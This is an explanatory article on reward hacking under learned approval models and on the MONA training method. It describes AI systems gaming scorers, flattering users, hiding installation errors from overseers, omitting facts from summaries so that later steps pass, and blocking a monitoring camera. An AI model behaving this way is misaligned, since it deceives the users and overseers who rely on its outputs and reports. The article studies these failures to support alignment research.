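# Learned approval models and the measurement of reward hacking beyond toy environments

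## What a learned approval model is and what counts as reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, the agent, by scoring its behaviour and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. In chess, a program can determine the reward by checking who won. No program can check in this way whether an explanation of a diagnosis is sound or a summary is fair, so developers training language models on such tasks often use a second model to do the scoring. A learned approval model is a model of this kind that scores the agent's actions as a human overseer would. Reward hacking is earning a high score through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. Researchers try to measure how often this happens, and what a measured rate means depends on where the scores came from and on who or what counted the cases.

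### Policy, reward and training

An assistant that answers medical questions has a policy, a learned rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. The assistant draws its answer from this distribution. In the standard terms of reinforcement learning, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the response as the action. In the general theory, an agent acts many times, each action affects the next state, and training aims to maximize the sum of rewards over the whole sequence. Much work on language models uses a simpler case, the contextual bandit, in which each question is handled separately, with one prompt, one answer and one score.

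In each round of training, the assistant answers a batch of questions, the scorer gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm uses only the score, so it does this whether or not the answers are sound medical advice. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for an aim that the designer cannot compute.

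Optimisation pressure is how far training has pushed the policy towards higher proxy reward. Researchers often measure it by the distance between the trained policy and the starting one. Developers commonly limit that distance with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting distribution and has an adjustable strength β. Under-optimisation occurs when training stops too early, or uses too weak a signal, for the policy to learn either the intended task or ways to exploit the proxy. This matters for measurement because a policy that has learned neither has no reward hacking to detect.

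### Reward models fitted to human preferences

One common kind of learned approval model, usually called a reward model, starts from human comparisons. Developers show a doctor two answers to the same question and record which one the doctor prefers. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. The developers then look for a scoring function r that accounts for the recorded choices, and they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

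P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a doctor prefers A. If 73 of 100 doctors chose A, these scores fit the data almost exactly. If 95 did, the difference would need to be about 2.9. To fit a reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices across thousands of pairs as probable as possible. In practice, they take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole model on the comparisons.

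The formula uses only differences between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the doctors' choices just as well as 2 and 1. A reward of 7.3 has no meaning by itself, and nobody can convert a rise in average reward into units of medical quality. The model also picks up whatever correlated with the doctors' choices, so if doctors tended to choose longer and tidier answers because those answers were also more complete, length and tidiness may earn reward on their own. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward models score headers, lists and length highly, and how policies learn to produce them even where quality does not improve.

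### Language-model judges

The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose language model to score answers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes two ways to use a language model as a judge. Developers can ask the judge which of two answers a person would prefer, then fit a reward model to its choices as they would to a person's. They can also use the judge's scores directly as the reward.

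*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a procedure for the direct route. The prompt asks the judge for a score from 1 to 10. The researchers take the probability the judge assigns to each number, compute the weighted average, and rescale it to lie between −1 and 1. For example, a judge that put 60% on 8, 30% on 9 and 10% on 5 would produce an average of 8.0, or roughly 0.56 after a linear rescaling. One motive was that a fitted reward model can become outdated as training moves the policy's answers away from those used to fit it. A prompted judge avoids this problem because it isn't fitted to a set of the policy's answers, although it has preferences of its own.

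Newer judges write out their reasoning before they give a score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a reasoning model as the judge and contrasts it with reward models that return only a number and with deterministic verifiers, which are programs that check an answer against a known solution. The judge may evaluate one response, a pair or a list, with or without a reference answer. For medical questions, developers often add a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical prompts using such rubrics.

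Replacing doctors with a judge model saves a lot of labour but adds a layer of approximation. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that the training target is then a compression of another model's approximation of human values, and that the reward inherits that model's blind spots.

### Approval of an action and reward for its outcome

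Both kinds of scorer read an answer and estimate how good it is, without observing what happens to the patient. For agents that act over several steps, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) explicitly separates the immediate reward for an action from approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Approval should depend on whether the plan looks good to the overseer, not on its observed consequences.

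Suppose the medical assistant asks whether the patient takes blood thinners before recommending a painkiller. A doctor who approves the question can foresee why the answer will matter. With outcome reward, the question instead receives part of the credit for a good result after the consultation ends. Outcome reward can therefore teach a model things that no overseer would have predicted. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later understood that it was brilliant. Go has an exact reward, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the reward is flawed, a surprising move that scores well may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

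Many real arrangements fall between these two extremes. A doctor might approve the question after reading a simulated continuation of the consultation, or after seeing how the real one ended. Outcome dependence is the extent to which approval is based on what happened later rather than on a prediction.

### Definitions of reward hacking

Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way the system designer would not want if they understood. The condition "if they understood" means that a medical answer citing a non-existent trial still counts, even if the citation is convincing enough to please the designer.

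Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising a proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, which leaves open how to recognise hacking in a given case.

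*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving before optimisation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over what the base policy does, and reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. Rewarding the exact opposite of the designer's aim would produce terrible results, but few people would call it reward hacking, and the correlation requirement excludes it. If optimising a reasonable proxy produces mediocre work, that counts as reward hacking only if the true reward is lower than under the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. The two correlate under ordinary human driving. A policy trained on speed alone learned to park cars across the motorway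 on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway flowed freely, and the true reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

The same training run can count as reward hacking under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose training makes the medical assistant more accurate but also teaches it to end each answer by praising its own thoroughness, which the judge rewards. Average quality is above the starting level, so no hacking has occurred under Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold. Under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, the praise counts as hacking because a designer who read the answers would object to it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and say hacking is occurring when bias is rising and true quality is flat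 or falling. By their definition, the self-praising assistant would count as hacking only once its accuracy stopped improving. The definition based on the designer's intent is the most useful for counting individual behaviours, though it depends most on someone's judgement of what the designer would reject.

### Failure at the task and failure to generalise

An assistant that gives bad medical advice and receives a low score for it has failed at the task but has not hacked the reward. In practice, failure and hacking can be hard to tell apart. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one cell at a time, without telling the models the goal. In the Boat Race gridworld, the designer wants laps of a circuit, but the visible reward is a proxy that comes from stepping on arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini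 repeatedly stepped on and off a single tile, which Çağatan and Zhao call an exploit. But it collected only 9.43 of visible reward, against 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which went round the track as intended. If hacking requires a high proxy reward, GPT-5-mini's behavior looks more like incompetence.

Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether models did badly only because they hadn't been told the task. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its score on the designer's real objective rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that ambiguity is not the main problem, since the Thinking model reached 48.42 without instructions. But the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models, so a fair share of the weaker model's apparent exploit came from not knowing the task.

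A model can also appear to behave well because it misunderstands its environment. Another of these gridworlds has a cell where the agent may be shut down, and the designer wants the agent not to resist. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as well as possible, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the shutdown cell for an object to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it had collected the object.

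Failure to generalise is different from reward hacking. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe systems that competently pursue an undesired goal even though the specification was correct, because the goal they learned led to the intended behaviour in training but not in new situations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes the two by the specification, which is wrong in specification gaming (a near-synonym of reward hacking) but consistent with several goals in goal misgeneralisation. If the medical assistant was trained only on adult cases and then recommends adult doses for children, a low rating of those answers by the training scorer points to a failure of generalisation, while a high rating points to a flaw in the reward.

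A learned approval model has to generalise, just as the policy does. A reward model fitted to ordinary answers may misjudge the unusual ones that a heavily trained policy produces. The misjudgement is a failure of the reward model to generalise, and a policy that scores higher because of it is hacking its reward. The literature uses these terms loosely, and Wang, Tian and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonymous or closely related names for reward hacking.

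### Single-step and multi-step hacking

Farquhar and colleagues call a hack single-step when one undesired action receives a high reward. For example, an answer might tell an anxious patient what they hope to hear and score well because the judge rewards a reassuring tone. A multi-step hack is an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high return, none of which is enough on its own.

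Suppose the medical assistant first summarizes the patient's record and then recommends a treatment, which a judge scores against the summary alone. If the assistant leaves a kidney condition out of the summary, the standard prescription will look correct in the second turn. The omission gains little without the prescription, and the prescription would score badly against an honest summary. An overseer who checks each turn separately may find both acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to detect partly because early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones in this way.

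Whether a hack counts as single-step depends on where a step ends. In *MONA*, a step ends at a reward or at a response from the environment that the policy could take into account. If the assistant had written the summary and the prescription in a single response, the same deception would be a single-step hack.

### Counting hacks with and without a known aim

Reward hacking is easy to count in gridworlds. Each environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) has a reward that the agent receives and a second function, hidden from the agent, that scores how well it does what the designer wants. When the intended behaviour is fully known, the experimenter can list the hacks in advance and count them. The experimenter can also compute oracle approval, a perfect overseer's score for every action, as Farquhar and colleagues did in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld where the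 agent can block the camera used to monitor it.

When researchers know the true reward function, they can also find errors in a learned one by comparing the two. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) fitted a reward function to 1,800 comparisons between pairs of runs in a tomato-watering gridworld. In many of these pairs, the better run visited more tomato cells. The fitted function gave credit every time the agent entered a tomato cell, whereas the true function gave credit only on the first visit, when the tomato was watered. The agent stayed in one tomato cell and collected reward indefinitely.

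Nobody has that function for medical answers. Leike and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that in real cases the function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wishes for, and that even the designer cannot access it. Wang, Hao and colleagues observe that when the medical assistant's scores go up, it is hard to tell whether the answers have improved or the policy has learned to exploit a weakness in the judge.

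Researchers address this with a reference reward, a stronger score that is not used in training and stands in for the designer's aim. Often it comes from the same kind of model as the proxy. In their study of reward-model edits, Wang and colleagues train against a reward model fitted to 3,000 pairs and use the average of two stronger reward models as their "gold" reward. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues use a larger reward model as the true reward. Unlike in their other environments, they did not train a policy on the true reward for comparison, because they had found that enough optimisation pressure could hack it too. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different developers, so that the result depends less on any one model, and describe the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. On medical and science answers, the panel's members score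 79 to 81 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human graders, which is about how well human graders agree with each other.

If the reference shares a weakness with the training scorer, a hack that exploits the weakness raises both scores and goes uncounted. Agreement among judges gives limited protection against this. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used two language models to label which runs were hacks. The two models gave the same label to 93.6% of runs, but agreement fell to 86.4% on the tasks that called for the most judgement. Cohen's kappa on those tasks was a moderate 0.52. Kappa discounts agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1. People also labelled 31 runs, most of them picked for difficulty. The two models agreed with each other on 23 of the clear cases, and the human label differed from theirs on five of those.

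## Theory: why training on learned approval moves behaviour

Whatever model scores the answers, training changes the policy according to how probable each answer was at the start and how highly it scored. This explains how a behaviour can spread when nobody chose to reward it.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Suppose a patient asks the medical assistant about a painkiller. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, and r(y) the score of that answer. Developers who use a KL penalty look for the policy π that maximises

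E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[log(π/π₀)]

E_π denotes the average over answers drawn from π. The KL term is zero only when the two policies are identical.

With no penalty, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With a penalty, the best policy is

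π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one logarithm turns the objective into

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique maximizer.

The optimum therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and 148 times as likely at β = 0.2. An answer with zero starting probability stays at zero, but language models give almost any text some small probability, so training can make a behaviour common even if nobody has seen it before.

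Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as evidence, so a mistaken score counts as evidence just as a correct one does. They also distinguish two kinds of failure. Developers may specify the wrong target distribution, which is how reward hacking arises, or training may fail to reach the distribution they specified, as in under-optimisation.

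*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the scores come from a learned model or a program that checks answers, but that practical algorithms only approximate this objective.

### The covariance law

Many runs stop well before π*, so it helps to know what a single step does. Take any feature f that one can compute from an answer, such as its number of headers. In a simple model of training, one step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η·r) and rescales, where η is the step size. For small η, exp(η·r) is close to 1 + η·r, and the new average of f is approximately

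E[f] + η·(E[f·r] − E[f]·E[r])

The bracket is the covariance of f and r, so the average changes by about η·Cov(f, r). Wang and colleagues tested this law on edited reward models. They identify it with the selection term of the Price equation in evolutionary biology.

The covariance is the average of the covariances within each prompt, because the policy chooses among answers to the same prompt. The effect of training on length therefore depends on whether longer answers score higher than shorter answers to the same prompt. If hard prompts attract long answers and low scores, that pattern across prompts does not push the policy towards shorter answers.

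Developers often edit an approval model and resume training. Training on the edited model moves the feature by η·Cov(f, r_new), whereas training on the old one would have moved it by η·Cov(f, r_old). The effect of the edit is the difference, η·Cov(f, Δr), where Δr is the change in each answer's score. Suppose the assistant gives four answers with equal probability, the old model gave them all the same score, and the edit changes their scores as follows.

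| Headers | Change in reward | Probability before | Probability after one step, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| 2 | −0.1 | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 25.0% | 26.5% |

The average number of headers is 3 and the average change in reward is 0. The products of the two columns are 0, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.8, which average 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5. One step with η = 0.2 raises the average number of headers by about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to about 3.1.

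The law holds only for small movements. At β = 0.1, the optimum π* gives the six-header answer 86% of the time, for an average of 5.7 headers. Extending the straight line, with 1/β in place of η, would give an average of 8 headers, more than any of the four answers contains. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove an exact version for the optimum, in which the average of f changes by Cov(f, exp(r/β))/Z, computed on the starting policy's answers.

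### Why nobody has to intend it

Neither version of the law depends on what anyone meant to reward. Suppose a judge gives one point for a warning about drug interactions and ignores layout. If the answers with four and six headers contain the warning and the other two do not, the covariance between headers and reward is 1.0. A step with η = 0.2 then adds 0.2 headers, even though deleting every header would leave every score unchanged. Wang and colleagues use this deletion test to define the price of a feature, which is the average drop in score when one removes the feature and keeps all other text. Training under an edit that raises only the price of headers can also make answers longer, because longer answers tend to have more headers.

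The same law applies to extra headers, which do little harm, and to invented citations. For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between answers with and without the feature, where p is the share of the policy's answers that have it. If the assistant invents citations in 20% of its answers, p(1 − p) is 0.16. At 1% it is about 0.01, so the same reward gap changes the rate about one-sixteenth as fast. A rare hack therefore spreads slowly at first and speeds up as it becomes common, and a short training run may end before anyone can detect it.

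Shapira and colleagues trace one such gap to the raters who compared the answers. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can make the reward model favour agreement. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them is positive.

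A reward model can score correction above agreement even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of such pairs, and 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where agreement would be dangerous. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher, because the strong preference for correction in the dangerous pairs outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the rest.

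To see how often the gap favours agreement, Shapira and colleagues instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the researchers then sampled several ordinary answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose with the number of answers sampled on those prompts and fell on the others. The percentage describes how reward models score answers that a model was instructed to write, not how often a trained assistant would flatter its users.

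The direction can also change with optimisation pressure. Under weak pressure, it depends on the gap in average reward. As the pressure increases, the factor exp(r/β) gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can then reverse the direction.

### How the policy leaves the reward model's data

A reward model also has the least data at extreme scores, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy that drifts too far from its starting point may exploit the model's weaknesses. The formula for π* shows why if we write the score as q + e, where q is the answer's true quality and e is the model's error. Since exp((q + e)/β) equals exp(q/β)·exp(e/β), π* gives an answer the same extra weight for being overrated by one point as for being one point better.

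Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that the reward model overrates by 3 points, and all other answers score the same. A set of 2,000 answers used to fit the reward model has an 82% chance of containing no example of the phrase, so the developers would probably have no data to correct the error. The optimal policy uses the phrase in 0.2% of its answers at β = 1, 4% at β = 0.5, and 94% at β = 0.25. Developers who checked the reward model on ordinary answers would almost certainly miss the flaw, and those who checked the policy at β = 1 would need to read several hundred answers to find one case.

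In their rubric-based work, Wang and colleagues divide the error e into bias b and noise. If the noise is fresh each time the judge scores an answer, its covariance with any feature averages out to zero, so it slows training without changing its direction. An error that the judge repeats whenever it sees the same kind of answer is part of the bias, even if it looks arbitrary, because training can accumulate it.

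Putting quality and bias into the covariance law as features gives their rates of change in one step:

- quality changes by about η·(Var(q) + Cov(q, b))
- bias changes by about η·(Var(b) + Cov(q, b))

Suppose that early in training the variance of quality is 1, the variance of bias is 0.25, and the covariance between them is −0.1. Quality then rises by 0.9η per step and bias by 0.15η. Later, most of the assistant's answers are about equally good, so the variance of quality has shrunk to 0.05. If the other two values are unchanged, quality now falls by 0.05η per step while bias still rises by 0.15η. The proxy reward increases throughout. Skalse and colleagues point to published training curves with this overall shape, in which the true reward first climbs with the proxy and then collapses, sometimes suddenly.

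By this account, hacking begins once the policy has made all the improvements in quality that the judge can detect, so it can begin even if the judge does not change. A rate of hacking measured early in training may therefore be a poor guide to the rate later on.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise.

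Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so that selecting for a high proxy score yields less of the goal than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a range where the correlation no longer holds. Medical answers may improve as they grow from one sentence to ten, but a policy optimised further for length can end up writing answers too long for patients to finish.

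Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers are both longer and better, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. For example, an assistant might add a note telling the judge that a doctor had already verified the answer. The paper excluded this variant because its models were too weak to attempt it, and warned that the trends it measured might not hold for models that could.

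The variants call for different remedies. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest to deal with, since a Bayesian can lower a high score by the amount probably due to luck. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes abruptly. Samples from the starting policy reveal the covariances behind the regressional and causal variants, but little about answers that the policy does not yet give.

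### Whether a proxy can be safe by design

An unhackable proxy, as Skalse and colleagues define it, would avoid these problems. It never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, though it may simplify by giving equal scores to policies that the true reward scores differently. Whether a useful one exists depends on the set of policies considered.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though its true reward is 1 rather than 2.

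The safe proxy becomes unsafe if the robot may choose its actions at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards disagree about which policy is better. The general proof uses the fact that expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If a set of policies allows the action probabilities to vary slightly in every direction, two linear functions that never disagree on that set must rank all its policies identically, unless one of the functions is constant.

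Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, therefore doesn't rescue a proxy, because both sets still have volume. Language models choose their words by probability and can shift those probabilities by small amounts, so the result applies to them. Finite sets of policies are more favourable, because for them there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

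The theorem is a much weaker guide to what training will do. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order, however small the difference and even if training would never reach those policies. The definition also covers harmless cases, where some behaviour has a low proxy reward and a high true one. For example, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would fit, but they remark that this is very unlikely to happen while it learns to wash dishes. They also cite earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy produced hacking in five of nine settings. The covariance law predicts only the direction of the next training step. While quality and proxy reward covary positively, that step improves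 both, even if the proxy is hackable.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The errors described so far come from imperfect raters or imperfect fitting. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can also go wrong when raters see only part of what the agent did, even if the raters are consistent, comparisons are unlimited and the model is perfectly fitted.

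In this model, the agent observes the full state of its environment, while the human sees only partial information, such as a log. The human infers what probably happened from each log and prefers the one that suggests the better outcome. A reward model fitted to these choices recovers the value the human expects after seeing a log, and training maximises that expected value instead of the true value.

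Lang and colleagues' example is a software assistant that installs drivers and can hide error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the error is visible and −7 if it is hidden, because the user then does not know what to repair. Leaving the system alone is worth 0. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so the empty log looks worth −1.4. Training therefore favours hiding the error, although that is the worse outcome, unless the user puts the chance of a hidden failure above about 71%.

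Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the human overestimates the agent's performance by more than they would under the best policy. They call the opposite distortion overjustification, in which the agent makes the outcome worse for the user in order to reduce an underestimate. Suppose a quiet, successful installation is worth 6, but a user who sees a short log thinks it equally likely that nothing happened, and so values it at 3. A long log proves the success, but the time spent reading it lowers the value to 5. The approval model scores the long version at 5 and the short one at 3, so the assistant learns to over-explain, even though the short version is worth more to the user.

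The theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observations. If the policy that looks best to the human is worse than the true optimum, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem compares ideal policies and doesn't establish how far a real training run moves towards either.

The problem would disappear if the human knew exactly which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly about the environment, because their estimates would then be right on average. The user in the example would learn how often empty logs concealed failures and rate them lower. A reward model fitted before training cannot make this correction, because it reflects the human's beliefs about an agent that had not yet learned to hide anything. Developers could try to model the human's beliefs explicitly. Lang and colleagues find that this sometimes recovers the true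 values, but that in other realistic cases no amount of feedback is enough to determine which of the remaining possibilities is correct.

A reference judge that reads the same log has this weakness too, so the measured rate of hacking would fall as the assistant got better at hiding its failures. Lang and colleagues also leave out agents that tell the overseer directly what their actions achieved. Gridworld experiments examine the related incentive to interfere with the overseer's later judgements.

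### Size and order

The theory gives the direction of a small change more reliably than its size. Wang and colleagues, in their study of reward-model edits, combine the early and late stages of training in one formula, under which a feature has moved after t steps by about

Cov(f, Δr)·(1 − exp(−ηβt)) / β

Early on this reduces to ηt·Cov(f, Δr), and β has no effect. After a long time it approaches Cov(f, Δr)/β. The theory doesn't give the effective η, which depends on the algorithm and on how widely the scores are spread. The final level is also uncertain. In the main experiment 1/β was 200, but the multipliers that fitted the changes in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps were between 41 and 49. The covariance also changes as the policy moves, so it has to be measured again.

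*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that which form applies depends on the distribution of the largest gaps between measure and goal, and that long tails favour harm. These gaps are rare, so developers have few examples of them, just as a sample of 2,000 answers usually misses a phrase that appears in one answer in 10,000.

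We also cannot predict from theory which of a judge's flaws the policy will exploit first. The covariance law suggests looking for behaviours that the policy already shows fairly often and that accompany high scores, but measuring these requires samples from the policy. In their rubric-based training runs, Wang and colleagues gave a judge one known bias at a time, across eight combinations of bias and task. Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and in two runs it never appeared. The same bias towards particular words took hold at about step 116 on an instruction-following task and step 460 on a medical one. Biases generally took hold sooner when the favoured behaviour had accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps, although that pattern rests on only six runs.

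## Small controlled experiments where the right behaviour is known

At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Farquhar and colleagues presented Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which they tested on small artificial tasks where they knew the intended behaviour. MONA trains the agent to optimize only one step ahead, and the agent takes later steps into account through an overseer's approval. A later study replaced the perfect overseer in one of these tasks with a learned one.

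### One-step optimisation with far-sighted approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows it. At step i, it looks for the action that maximises the average of

r_i + γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + …

where r_i is the reward at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops every term after the first and adds approval, so that the agent maximises

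r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here s_i is the state and a_i the action. The term r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's approval.

In the earlier example, a medical assistant leaves a kidney condition out of a patient's summary so that its standard prescription will look correct. If an honest summary leads to a prescription that scores 0.6 and the doctored one to a prescription that scores 1.0, ordinary training credits the omission with the extra 0.4. Under MONA, the prescription's score doesn't affect the summary's reward. If the overseer notices the missing condition, the omission loses approval. If the overseer misses it, the two summaries earn about the same approval, and training doesn't favour either. MONA can therefore work with an overseer who cannot detect the hack, provided that the overseer does not prefer the hack's first step to an honest one.

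Good plans that the overseer doesn't understand get no credit either. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, and do not recommend it for current systems. But they prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would collect, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, and is optimal if the expert is. Both results concern the environment's reward, which may not match what the designer wanted.

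Training on approval predates MONA. Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, and Farquhar and colleagues describe their approval signal as a formal, testable version of a similar target. They also cite the "decoupled approval" of Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2020), which also guides an agent by something other than its own future reward, but under stronger assumptions. MONA differs from process supervision, in which developers score each step of a solution. Process supervision usually passes later rewards back to earlier steps, so it favours steps that both look good and lead to a high final score, however that score is reached.

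### What the agent gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. This holds exactly when the graph has a chain of arrows from the agent's action, through the quantity, to something that counts towards the score.

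Under ordinary training, every later reward counts. A chain of arrows runs from the assistant's summary through each later state to each later reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all those states and rewards. Under MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count. The agent has a control incentive on those two scores and on the state its action immediately produces, but not on later states or rewards, because no chain runs through them to anything that counts (Theorem 3.1).

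The theorem applies only if the graph is correct. If the overseer waits to see how the consultation ended before approving the summary, the graph gains an arrow from later states to approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control those states. Even with the correct graph, the agent benefits from influencing the approval of its current action, for example by making a poor plan sound promising. MONA therefore does not address single-step hacks such as flattery.

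An agent can still behave badly without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues build a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91. A one-step agent could likewise carry out a multi-step hack by accident if the preparation for it happened to score well. They consider this much less dangerous than a training process that searches for hacks, because long hacks are hard to find by chance.

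Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted agent. Filan (2025), interviewing MONA author David Lindner on an AI safety research podcast, restated one of Ngo's arguments with an example. An AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines how the book will turn out. The imagined book is propaganda for AI, but the overseer either doesn't realise this or likes it anyway, and expects the book to sell. The overseer therefore approves the paragraph, and training rewards the first step of a long plan without using the outcome of any later step.

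In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that the agent keeps an incentive to make the overseer expect a good outcome and that a model may pursue hacks its training did not encourage. They claim only that training no longer rewards the agent for preparing to collect an undeserved reward later. Earlier in the interview with Filan, Lindner also argued that this preparation would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an ordinary action, whereas in practice it tends to look strange. That is a good answer for an agent that pushes a box in front of a camera, but a weaker one for the book. An overseer who misjudges the finished book will make the same mistake about every paragraph, and training can accumulate that bias.

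### Six ways to construct approval

How well approval avoids these problems depends on how the overseer arrives at it. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of constructing approval, ordered in the table roughly from safest to least safe. Approval depends more on outcomes further down the table.

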